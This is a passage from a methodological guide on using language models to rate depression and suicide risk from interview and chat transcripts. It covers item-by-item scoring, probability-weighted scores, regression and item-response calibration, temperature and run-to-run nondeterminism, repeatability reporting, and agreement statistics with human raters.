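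Lin measured the effect on real interviews. One of the five instructions told the models to rate only what the participant explicitly reported and to treat undiscussed symptoms as "not at all". Compared with the other four, it lowered the median share of people who screened positive by 27 percentage points. It changed 21% of decisions at the usual threshold of 10. It also changed who ranked highest, but this effect was smaller, altering 14% of decisions when every rater had to select the same number of people.

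Outside structured interviews, it makes more sense to code unmentioned symptoms as missing and report how many items the text covered. Having the model infer them is harder to defend because the score then depends on patterns the model has learned about depressed people in general. Inferred scores may still predict a questionnaire total well, since symptoms of depression tend to occur together, but they shouldn't be presented as measures of that person's individual symptoms.

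A poorly designed scale can mix up these rules. In Watson and colleagues' prompt about whether the writing suggested depression, the middle answer, 3 out of 5, meant "Neutral / Cannot Determine", so a student whose text contained no relevant information scored higher for depression than one whose text gave mild evidence of good health. In the data from real students, that prompt was not among the most informative for any text, though the study can't show that the middle answer was the reason.

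### Rating items and adding them up

A model can rate each item separately, or read the whole interview and give the total directly. Kebe and colleagues compared these methods on the MADRS total. Rating the items and adding them up reduced the average error of Qwen 2.5 72B from 5.53 to 3.80 points, and that of GPT-OSS 120B from 6.80 to 3.78. Most of the other models also improved. When asked for the total, the reasoning models often tried to go through the symptoms on their own, but separate prompts for each item still worked better.

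Errors on separate items partly cancel out when they go in different directions. Suppose a model is off by an average of 0.8 points on each of the ten items. If the errors are unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, the average error of the sum is 0.8 × √10, or about 2.5 points. If every error goes in the same direction, the average error is 8 points. Kebe and colleagues found errors of about 3.8 points, which is closer to 2.5 than to 8 and suggests that the models' errors were mostly specific to the item.

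Lin's results are less favourable to adding up item scores. With digit answers, sums and direct totals ranked people equally well. The chance that a person who screened positive on the PHQ-8 scored higher than one who didn't was 0.78 with either method. But the sums overestimated severity more than the direct totals did in 8 of 11 models. A model that gives a 1 to each symptom the interview barely covered adds several points to the total.

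Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Kebe and colleagues used a clinical scale and interviews between patients and clinicians, and some of their models were much larger. Lin used self-reported PHQ-8 scores, a virtual interviewer that didn't ask about every symptom, and models that answered without reasoning. Both results could also be true, since Lin's ranking measure ignores whether scores are too high, while the error in points that Kebe and colleagues report takes this into account. A researcher can try both methods on a few dozen texts that people have already rated.

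An ordinary program should add up the item scores, whichever model rates the items. *HiMA-MDD* (2026) describes a system in which the model scores the PHQ-8 items against fixed rubrics, and a fixed rule outside the model adds up the scores and applies the threshold of 10. This removes the model's arithmetic as a source of error and leaves a record of which symptoms produced the total. The threshold can also be changed later without running the model again.

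### Giving each item its own part of the interview

Models can also overlook evidence in the middle of a long transcript. In the first version of their study, from January 2025, Kebe and colleagues gave the model only the part of the interview about the item it was rating, and the average error of the MADRS total fell from 4.90 to 3.69 points.

A person or a model first has to divide the interview by item. To do this, Fodor and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read the whole transcript once for each of the ten items, along with the interview guide's description of that item. Its sorting closely matched human sorting for every item, and three separate runs gave nearly the same results.

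The human sorting assigned each utterance to a single section of the interview, although an utterance can be relevant to several. "I lie awake worrying about money" is evidence about both sleep and inner tension, but if a researcher sorts utterances this way before rating, the inner-tension prompt may not include it. A single sentence in a diary entry often touches on several symptoms, and splitting up the entry could remove the context needed to understand it.

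### Using the whole distribution of answers

A model's answer of "2" hides how close it came to giving a different score. Suppose that for the sleep item it assigns a probability of 0 to the answer 0, 0.05 to 1, 0.50 to 2 and 0.45 to 3. The most likely answer is 2. The average weighted by probability, called the expected value, is higher:

expected score = 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.45 = 2.40

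Another person might have probabilities of 0, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The most likely answer is again 2, but the expected value is 1.60. If all eight PHQ-8 items looked like this, both people would get 16 under the most-likely-answer rule, while their expected totals would be 19.2 and 12.8. The expected value keeps this difference, so it can rank people more finely.

However, scoring by expected value also pulls scores towards the middle of the scale. For someone with no symptoms, the model might assign 0.85 to the answer 0, 0.10 to 1, 0.04 to 2 and 0.01 to 3. The expected value is 0.21, and over eight items that adds up to 1.68 points for a person whose most likely answers are all 0. Severely depressed people lose points in the same way, because the expected value can reach 3 only if the model assigns that answer a probability of 1. The questionnaire's usual threshold may therefore not fit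 these scores.

The probabilities must also add up to 1 over the permitted answers. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), a paper on rating how hard texts are to read, gives a formula that goes down the list of most probable tokens and adds up each number multiplied by its probability, stopping at the first token that isn't a number. Suppose "3" has a probability of 0.60, "4" has 0.20, and the next token is a word. The formula gives 2.6, which is lower than either number. Dividing by the total probability of the two numbers, 0.80, gives 3.25. Lin rescaled the probabilities this way and also kept the original total, which shows how likely a model was to give an answer that wasn't permitted.

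Companies that run models on their own servers often limit access to token probabilities. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for only the twenty most probable tokens at each position. That is usually enough for a digit from 0 to 3. A MADRS total such as 27 is harder, because it may take up two tokens, and the company returns probabilities only along the answer the model gave. Lin ran the models locally and calculated the probability of every total from 0 to 24, with a correction so that the "1" at the start of "12" didn't count as a total of 1.

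When a model reasons before it answers, a program that reads the first digit in the output can mistake part of the reasoning, such as the 2 in "she mentions 2 bad nights", for the rating. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of models that grade answers about images, looks for the word "Score:" and takes the first permitted digit after it. If the word is missing, the program looks for "score" or "rating" with a digit close by. If a permitted digit isn't among the twenty tokens that the company returns, the program gives it a probability of one in 100,000.

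Expected values are also less useful when the model reasons before scoring. Once it has written that the patient sleeps badly on most nights, the digit that follows is nearly certain. The probabilities for that digit don't show that the model might have reasoned differently on another run.

### Answers that aren't scores

A model may give an answer that can't be used, such as a range ("2–3"), a number outside the scale, a remark that the transcript doesn't contain enough information, or a refusal to rate someone who mentions suicide. The researcher should decide how to handle each case before the study starts. One option is to ask again a fixed number of times and then record the item as missing. Recording it as 0 is a mistake because it turns a technical failure into a healthy score. Dropping the person can also distort the results, particularly if refusals are more common for the most severely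 ill patients.

Failures can go unnoticed when a program processes the results. In Lin's first run, two sets of outputs from one small model contained no usable probabilities, and the analysis left that model out of a median without any warning. After Lin generated the outputs again, the main results were the same, but one preregistered prediction that had seemed to hold no longer did. Lin then added a check that rejects empty or incomplete files before the analysis starts. A conversion error had also replaced empty turns in six transcripts with "nan", so the models read text that nobody had spoken.

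An answer can also have the right format and contain almost no information. Lee and colleagues asked a model to rate from 0 to 10 how far each participant's language focused on themselves rather than on other people, and it answered 8 for 137 of 140 participants. Each answer is valid, and only the full set shows that the question barely distinguishes between people. Watson and colleagues guarded against this by discarding any combination of text and prompt for which the model didn't use all five scores. Tabulating how often a model gives each score takes a few minutes and is worth doing before any comparison with human ratings.

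### Combining many ratings by regression

Adding up item scores assumes that each symptom counts equally and that the model uses the scale as people do. Lee and colleagues made neither assumption. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer 23 questions about each of the DAIC-WOZ interviews described earlier, one per prompt, on the scale from 0 to 10. Eight questions covered the PHQ-8 symptoms. Five covered language, such as how negative it was, and ten covered habits of thought common in depression, such as expecting the worst without evidence.

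They then fitted a linear regression on 140 participants:

predicted PHQ-8 = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × answer 1 + *b*₂ × answer 2 + … + *b*₂₃ × answer 23

The weights *b* are the values that bring the predictions as close as possible to the participants' own PHQ-8 scores, so the model's answers don't have to be on the right scale. If the model rates everyone's sleep problems two points too high, the constant *b*₀ corrects for this.

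The predictions were off by an average of 2.91 points on 46 other participants and 2.86 points on the 86 interviews from the later extension of the corpus. Lee and colleagues also tried a single question about how severe the participant's depressive symptoms were and converted the answers to PHQ-8 scores with the same kind of regression, which gave errors of 3.51 and 3.87 points. Since both versions were fitted, the lower errors of the first must come from asking more questions. When the model instead answered questions on unrelated topics, such as political opinions and food, the errors rose above 5 points.

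Most of the gain seems to come from the eight symptom questions, which alone gave an error of 2.97 in the group of 46. Adding the other 15 questions lowered the error by only 0.06 points in that group, and from 3.14 to 3.07 in a 56-person part of the later extension. Using only the language questions or only the thought-habit questions worked reasonably well in the group of 46, with errors of 3.40 and 3.60, but these questions largely repeated what the symptom questions had already contributed.

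Lee and colleagues compared the model's symptom ratings with the participants' own answers to the same items, and the two correlated for seven of the eight symptoms. The exception was moving or speaking unusually slowly or restlessly, which is hard to detect from a transcript. The MADRS models similarly did badly on apparent sadness. Nobody checked the ratings of thought habits against a clinician's judgement, so a high weight on "expecting the worst" might reflect general gloom rather than that specific habit.

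The method needs a criterion for everyone in the fitting group, and 140 people is a small sample to estimate 23 weights. The weights are specific to this model, prompt and population, so a clinic with older patients, or one that switches to a newer model, would have to fit them again. Researchers with thousands of rated interviews can train a model to produce the score itself, as Fodor and colleagues did.

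### Calibrating text scores with questionnaire items

Watson and colleagues use a method they call Information-Determined Scoring to add model-scored text to a questionnaire. A researcher writes several simple prompts, treats each combination of a text and a prompt as a possible extra questionnaire item, and keeps the combinations that add the most information.

Information has an exact meaning in item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate people's answers to an underlying trait. For a yes-or-no item, one common model gives the probability of a yes as

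P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the person's level of depression, *b* is the level at which a yes and a no are equally likely, and *a* is how sharply the item separates people above and below that level. The item's information at θ is *a*² × P × (1 − P). When θ equals *b*, an item with *a* = 2 has an information value of 1, four times the 0.25 of an item with *a* = 1. A test's information is the sum of its items' information, and the more it has, the smaller the standard error (margin of uncertainty) of each person's score.

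Each of the 693 students had written an essay and completed twelve sentences, and another model had translated these 13 texts from Chinese. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored each text with the four prompts described above, giving 52 possible items. The researchers fitted each of these together with the 19 questionnaire items, holding the questionnaire's values of *a* and *b* fixed. Otherwise, the text scores could have shifted the meaning of the scale towards whatever the model's scores reflected.

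They kept only the best prompt for each text. Something like a sad assignment or a bad translation affects every score from the same essay, so counting two of those scores as separate evidence would exaggerate the precision. Prompts asking for a comparison with a typical peer, the level of concern or the emotional content each worked best for some texts.

They tested the result on 231 students whose data they hadn't used to choose the prompts, simulating a test in which a computer picks each question based on the answers so far. Adding all 13 text scores lowered the standard error by 10.3% on average. After ten questions, 46.3% of students had reached a standard error of 0.3 or less, compared with 35.5% without the texts. After all 19 questions, the figures were 54% and 50%, so the text scores help most when the questionnaire is short. They improved the match with a separate rating of suicidal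 intent only slightly. After all 19 questions, the test explained 23% of the variation in that rating, up from 21% without the texts.

The gains were larger in a set of 3,000 simulated students, where the text scores were equivalent to up to 16 extra questions instead of about six. Another language model wrote those texts from a description that included each student's intended level of depression. It was told not to mention depression directly, but its texts probably reflect depression more clearly than a real teenager's sentence about their plans for next week.

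With Information-Determined Scoring, researchers don't need expert ratings of the texts, but they still need several hundred people who have both written something and filled in the questionnaire. The method also favours prompts whose scores follow the questionnaire closely, because the questionnaire defines the trait. If an essay revealed a kind of depression that the 19 items miss, the method would discard a prompt that detected it, because the prompt would appear uninformative.

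## Temperature zero and whether the score repeats

A score is hard to use if the model would score the same text differently on another run. Researchers usually try to prevent this by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from the model's choice of tokens. Some variation remains even then, and several recent commercial models no longer accept the setting.

### What temperature does

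Before a model picks a token, it computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

P(token *i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / (e^(*z*₁ / *T*) + e^(*z*₂ / *T*) + … + e^(*z*ₙ / *T*))

Here *z* is a token's logit, *n* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and *T* is the temperature. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, so the most likely token gets a larger share of the probability.

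Suppose a model is rating someone's sleep problems and only two scores are likely, a 2 with a logit of 2.0 and a 3 with a logit of 1.9 (invented figures). The table shows how often the model would give each score and how often two separate runs would match.

| Temperature | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Chance that two runs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 38% | 53% |
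| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 61% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the formula and picks the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 barely improves repeatability here because the two logits are so close. With logits of 5 and 2, the model would give the more likely answer 95% of the time at temperature 1 and practically always at 0.2. A low but positive temperature therefore improves repeatability most for ratings that were already fairly stable.

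This matters when software does not accept a temperature of exactly zero. In *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025) had two models divide stories into events, 20 times at each of three temperatures. Their LLaMA 3 setup accepted only positive values, so they used 0.1 as their zero. For a near tie like the one in the table, two runs at 0.1 would still differ 39% of the time.

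At a temperature of exactly zero, the model gives a 2 every time, but the evidence for a 2 over a 3 is as weak as before. A slight change in the prompt or the arithmetic could make the answer a 3.

If all eight PHQ-8 items were near ties like this one, every run at temperature zero would give the same total, while totals at temperature 1 would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.

### Why temperature zero still varies

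Computers keep only a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines (2025) give the example of a computer that keeps three digits, which stores the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. On a real computer, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. They also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, although the correct sum was zero.

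Computing a model's logits takes many additions, which a graphics processor (GPU) divides among its cores. Thinking Machines argue that the unpredictable order in which these cores finish, a common explanation for varying output, is not the main cause. They ran one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, and they point out that the calculations behind a token normally don't depend on which core finishes first.

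The order of addition depends on the size of the batch. A server processes requests from many users together because this is faster, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, so a transcript sent once at a quiet time and again at a busy time gets slightly different logits. The text of the other users' requests doesn't affect the rating.

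A slight difference in the logits usually doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks, because the leading token is far enough ahead. When two tokens are nearly tied, it can change the choice. If the model writes an explanation before its score, one different word can change the rest of the explanation.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these small differences. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion weights 50 times on the same prompts, each time in a batch with other prompts, and recorded the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

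The softmax explains this pattern. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, but the same change in a logit moves a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. Raising a token's logit by 0.1 moves its probability from 0.500 to 0.525, but only from 0.990 to 0.991. At temperature zero, a rating is therefore more likely to change between runs when two scores have nearly equal probabilities, such as 52% and 48%.

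Larger batches increased the variation, while the type of GPU and the size of the model made little difference. Fu and colleagues tested only models that fit on one GPU, and note that spreading a model over several GPUs could add more variation.

Thinking Machines sent an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

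Thinking Machines then rewrote the arithmetic programs, known as kernels, so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical, but the new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after some optimization. Thinking Machines had put little effort into making the kernels fast, so the gap could shrink.

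Research groups that run an open model on their own machine can more simply make the arithmetic repeat by sending the transcripts one at a time, or always in the same batches, on the same hardware and software. A new GPU or a software update may change the results.

### How often answers changed in tests

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of these settings, which is now mainly of historical interest. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, they gave five models, including GPT-4o and Mixtral-8x7B, eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They ran every set ten times at temperature zero with a fixed seed, a number that makes the random draws the same each time. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs.

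The answers varied less than the wording. On questions about following directions, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but wrote exactly the same text for only 46%. Its answers were much less stable in college mathematics, where it answered 88% of the questions correctly in at least one run but only 44% correctly in every run. Answers were less stable when outputs were longer. When Atil and colleagues ran the smallest of the five models on their own GPUs without the usual speed-ups, its results no longer varied, which fits the batch explanation.

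Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked open models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They called a model consistent on a question if it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79% of the questions at temperature 0.3 and 50% at temperature 1. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% and 94% at those temperatures.

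At temperature 0.3, the smaller model answered about a fifth of the questions inconsistently, but the changes cancelled out, so its overall accuracy hardly moved from run to run (the standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points). Similarly, a clinic's average depression score could look stable while individual patients moved above and below the screening threshold. The larger model was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions at the same temperature, so its consistency did not show that an answer was right.

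The answers that the smaller model gave consistently were correct more often at temperature 1 (86%) than at 0.3 (73%), because fewer of its weakly supported answers stayed the same across ten random draws. Agreement between runs at a higher temperature can therefore help to identify the ratings that someone should check.

Results for Mixtral differed between the two studies. Atil and colleagues found that it chose the same option in all ten runs for only 7% of the college mathematics questions. Pinhanez and colleagues found it consistent on 98 to 99% of a general set of questions, even at temperature 1. The mathematics questions were probably harder, and Pinhanez and colleagues also stopped the model after three tokens, which left little room for answers to diverge. A rating prompt that asks for a single digit similarly leaves less room for variation than one that asks for an explanation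 first.

### Models that no longer accept a temperature

Many studies of text rating report a temperature of zero, but a researcher who repeats one with a newer commercial model may be unable to use that setting. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5-nano and got the error "Only the default (1) value is supported". Another user tested a chat version of GPT-5 and reported that it accepted a temperature but didn't return token probabilities.

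The rules differ between releases. Users' tests in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* show that OpenAI's reasoning models generally reject settings such as temperature, although GPT-5.2 accepts them with reasoning turned off. According to the thread *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature if the request doesn't mention reasoning, while GPT-5.5 rejects the same request because its default reasoning setting is different. OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 also reject a seed.

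Anthropic has also restricted these settings. In 2025, it told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would accept a temperature or a top-p value (which limits the draw to the most probable tokens), but not both. With Claude Opus 4.7, any value other than the default returns an error, according to the developer's guide *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026). The guide also says Anthropic explained that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs.

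Researchers who reach a model through an intermediary may not see an error. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, announced that it ignores the temperature setting for Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states the same for Sonnet 5. A script that requests a temperature of zero runs normally there, so its user could report that setting in a paper even though it was never applied.

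Other companies still offer the setting, and Cohere's *Temperature* page says that zero "will always yield the same output". The results above are a good reason to test this claim on a few dozen transcripts before relying on it.

When a model's temperature is fixed at its default, each rating is one random draw from the scores it could have given. If its token probabilities are also unavailable, the only way to find out how much those scores vary is to run it several times on the same text.

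### A test on crisis chats

Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of temperature on clinical text in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk assessment*. They used conversations from krisenchat, a German service where people up to 25 can chat with counsellors. From 439 cases that already had ratings, they drew 100, 25 at each of four risk levels. All the users were female, at least 14 years old and seeking help for themselves.

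Four psychologists from the service's suicide-prevention unit independently rated each case on the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, which has 16 yes-or-no items, such as hopelessness, hearing voices, a suicide plan and a recent loss. Five items count three points each and the rest count one. A total of 4 or less means low risk, 5 to 8 moderate, 9 to 11 high, and 12 or more very high. The scale counts risk factors and doesn't estimate the chance that a particular person will attempt suicide.

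Thomas and colleagues ran a compressed version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model now well behind the best ones, on one GPU. They tried three kinds of prompt: one with only the question from the scale's manual (zero-shot), one with examples added (few-shot), and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought). They ran each prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, with 30 repetitions, which came to 4,320 ratings per case.

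They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient that is 1 when all 30 runs match and about 0 when they match no better than chance. To test accuracy, they took the majority answer of the 30 runs on each item, added up these answers and compared the resulting risk level with the experts' majority rating. The table shows repeatability and sensitivity at each temperature. Sensitivity is the share of cases at a given risk level that the model placed at that level.

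| Risk level and prompt | Alpha at 0 | Alpha at 0.5 | Alpha at 1 | Sensitivity at 0 | Sensitivity at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, zero-shot | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Moderate, few-shot | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Moderate, chain-of-thought | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| High, zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| High, few-shot | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
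| High, chain-of-thought | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Very high, zero-shot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Very high, few-shot | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Very high, chain-of-thought | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Scores were much more repeatable at temperature zero. For moderate risk with chain-of-thought prompts, alpha was 0.98 at temperature zero and 0.27 at temperature 1. Chain-of-thought prompts lost the most repeatability as the temperature rose, probably because each sentence of reasoning gave the runs another chance to diverge. The small differences that remained at zero may have arisen because Mixtral sends each token to a few of its specialised sub-networks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. Thomas and colleagues favour this explanation but didn't test it.

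The most repeatable ratings were among the worst matches to the experts' ratings. With the zero-shot prompt at temperature zero, all 30 runs agreed on which cases were high risk, but the model found only 5% of the cases that the experts had rated high. The four expert psychologists agreed with each other much less, with an alpha of 0.63 for high risk, so a comparison of repeatability alone would have favored the model. The model rated more than half of all cases as low risk (calculated from the published figures), while the experts rated only a quarter as low.

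Higher temperatures hardly changed sensitivity, and in one case seemed to improve it. With few-shot prompts, a majority vote over 30 runs identified 48% of high-risk cases at temperature zero and 62% at temperature 1, although single runs were far less repeatable at temperature 1. The margins of error overlap, so the improvement may be due to chance. Still, the result gives no reason to think that a vote over 30 varied runs does worse than one fixed answer.

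Thomas and colleagues also report an alpha of 0.67 between the zero-shot ratings and the experts' ratings for high risk, the highest of the three prompts. This seems inconsistent with a sensitivity of 0.05. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of other cases that the model kept out of the category), was 0.49, slightly below the 0.50 expected from guessing.

The likely reason is that the calculation pooled 30 identical model ratings of each case with four expert ratings, so most pairs of ratings matched regardless of what the experts thought. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an alpha of about 0.6 for such a pool, even if the model and the experts agree no better than chance. Thomas and colleagues' correction doesn't seem to have removed the problem. Anyone who repeats a rating should compare one score per text, such as the average, with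 the human score.

The figures for the total score are odd too. The four experts' totals had an alpha of −0.02, which means no agreement beyond chance, although the same experts agreed well on risk levels based on those totals. The calculation may have treated scores of 9 and 10 as no closer than scores of 0 and 20.

On single items, the model did well on concrete facts and badly on judgements. With few-shot prompts, its balanced accuracy was 0.97 for hearing voices and 0.80 for suicidal thoughts, but only 0.62 for social withdrawal, although the experts agreed closely on that item. With the zero-shot prompt, the model found only 4% of the suicide plans, and each missed plan lowers the total score by three points.

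The text the model saw is probably partly to blame. For each item, a search program picked the five passages it ranked most relevant, each up to 500 tokens long, and the model read only those. The typical user at very high risk had sent 370 messages over the whole counselling period, compared with 74 for the typical user at low risk. If the search missed the message about a plan, the model could not have used it at any temperature.

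### Reasoning that contradicts itself

Thomas and colleagues also read the model's step-by-step explanations. One contained both the statement that "the patient confirms having a plan for suicide" and the finding of "no explicit expression of current suicidal ideation". These conflict, because suicidal ideation means thinking about suicide, which includes planning it.

In another explanation, the model recorded that the patient often talked about intense suicidal thoughts, but did not count them as ideation because there was no plan or intent, though the scale requires neither. Elsewhere, with similar text and the same settings, it counted suicidal thoughts "with an intensity of 65 out of 100" as ideation without requiring a plan.

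A repeatability figure wouldn't reveal the first kind of error, because at temperature zero the model could write the same contradiction 30 times and reach an alpha of 1. Repeated runs can expose the shifting definition of ideation, but only if the definition differs between runs. Otherwise, a person has to read the explanations, preferably for a sample that includes low-rated cases, because a case whose plan the model missed would be among them.

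### Ratings of word meaning at two temperatures

Ratings of single words make a cleaner test of temperature, since the model has no long transcript to search. *The Multidimensional Nature of Semantic Transparency in a Cross‐Linguistic Perspective* (Chen, Chersoni and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,675 Chinese compound nouns. Some have meanings that are easy to guess from their parts, such as the word for "snowman" ("snow" + "man"), while others don't, such as a word for "things" ("east" + "west"). Twenty people rated from 0 to 5 how predictable each meaning was and how much each part contributed to it.

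Three models answered the same questions, twice at temperature 0.2 and twice at 1.0. For the predictability question, the alphas were as follows.

| Model | Two runs at 0.2 | Two runs at 1.0 | All four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-plus | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

A lower temperature made every model's scores more repeatable, but by very different amounts. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced Qwen-plus's alpha only a little, but cut DeepSeek-V3's by more than half. The same temperature can produce different amounts of randomness in different models because its effect depends on how far apart each model's logits are.

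Qwen-plus gave the most repeatable ratings but agreed least with human raters. Across the 952 words that all the methods in the study covered, its ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with human predictability ratings, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4 and 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.

Chen and colleagues found that ratings averaged over all four runs correlated better with human ratings than those from either temperature alone. They suggest that a mix of temperatures may resemble a mix of human raters, some more consistent than others. A simpler explanation is that an average of four runs contains less noise than an average of two. It can also fall between whole numbers, which allows a finer ranking of words. They would need four runs at one temperature to separate these explanations.

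### One run, many runs or token probabilities

Scoring each text once at temperature zero costs little and removes the deliberate randomness in how the model chooses its output. Scores can still vary with server load, and a single run doesn't show when two scores were almost equally likely. This approach is reasonable for sorting thousands of texts if the researcher has scored a sample several times and found that few scores changed.

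Averaging several runs at a positive temperature reduces random variation from both sources. If the scores for one text have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of *s* / √*n*. In the example of eight near ties, averaging eight runs reduces the standard deviation of the total from 1.4 points to 0.5. Thomas and colleagues' few-shot ratings of moderate risk had an alpha of 0.55 for one run at temperature 1. By the Spearman-Brown formula given earlier, an average of 30 such runs would reach about 0.97, the same as one run at temperature zero.

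Averaging the scores is better than taking a majority vote. In the near tie between a 2 and a 3, the average of many runs settles at about 2.5, which reflects the doubt. A majority vote of 31 runs would come out as a 3 about four times in ten, and the researcher would see only a whole number, not how close the vote was. A vote makes more sense for yes-or-no items, but keeping the count still helps, because a 16 to 15 split shows more doubt than 31 to 0.

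Token probabilities can give the same information from one run. For a single-digit answer, the average of many runs at temperature 1 would approach the expected score described in the previous section. The probabilities also show near ties directly. Fu and colleagues suggest using them to estimate how unstable an answer is, which would mean flagging any rating whose leading score has a probability below about 0.9.

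Repeated runs are the better choice for models that reason before they answer, because the digit's probabilities then carry little information (see the previous section), and the only choice for models whose probabilities aren't available.

None of the three removes bias. If a model rates everyone three points too high on the PHQ-8, the average of a thousand runs will also be three points too high. Suppose the only other error is the run-to-run variation of 1.4 points. The typical (root-mean-square) error of one run is then √(3² + 1.4²), or 3.3 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 3.0, and no number of runs can bring it below 3. Errors that concern one person, such as misreading a joke as despair, also remain after averaging if the model makes them every time.

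Adding runs helps only until the run-to-run variation is well below the gap between the model and the human raters. After that, the money is better spent on a second model, a better rubric or more human ratings.

### Measuring and reporting repeatability

To measure repeatability, a researcher scores the same texts several times with the same configuration, starting a new conversation each time. Spreading the runs over different times of day lets the server load vary as it would in real use. Spreading them over months is a different test, because the company may have changed the model. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that commercial services may store earlier answers. If a service returns a stored answer, the second run is a copy of the first and can't be used to measure repeatability.

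The most useful measure of repeatability is the within-text standard deviation, in points on the scale. It is calculated by finding the variance of each text's scores across the runs, averaging these variances over all the texts, and taking the square root. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, two runs on the same text will differ by more than 2.77 (1.96 × √2) times this standard deviation about once in 20 times. With a standard deviation of 1.4 points, that threshold is 3.9 points, so a three-point fall in a patient's total between two sessions, each scored once by the model, could easily be noise.

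An ICC or alpha across runs is also worth reporting, but, as with human raters, it is higher when the people in the sample differ more. For a screening tool, the most relevant figure is the number of people who score above the threshold on some runs and below it on others.

A report might read like this (the figures are invented): "We scored each of 200 transcripts five times, on five different days, at the provider's default temperature, which we could not change. The within-text standard deviation of the PHQ-8 total was 0.8 points, so two runs on the same transcript differed by more than 2.2 points about 5% of the time. Eleven people (5.5%) reached the threshold of 10 on some runs but not on others."

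A study should also report the exact model name, the dates, the service used, the settings actually applied, and the number of unusable answers. If its score is the average of five runs, it should report the standard deviation of that average, which here is 0.8 / √5, or about 0.36 points. A clinic that plans to run the model only once per patient needs the standard deviation of a single run, 0.8 points.

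## Calculating agreement with human raters

Suppose a clinician scores five transcripts on the PHQ-8 as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and a model scores them as 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13. The model ranks the five people in the same order as the clinician but scores each of them three points higher. Agreement is perfect by some statistics and zero by others, so the statistic has to fit the kind of score and its intended use.

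### Totals

Two measures for totals are in scale points, which makes them easy to read:

offset = average of (model − human) = +3

MAE = average of |model − human| = 3

The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, is 1.00. It would also be 1.00 if the model doubled every score, because the pairs would still fall on a rising straight line.

The ICC divides the variation in the scores into parts. Person variance comes from differences between the people, offset variance from one rater scoring higher overall, and residual variance from everything else. The two common versions differ in whether they count the offset as an error:

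consistency ICC = person variance / (person variance + residual variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = person variance / (person variance + offset variance + residual variance)

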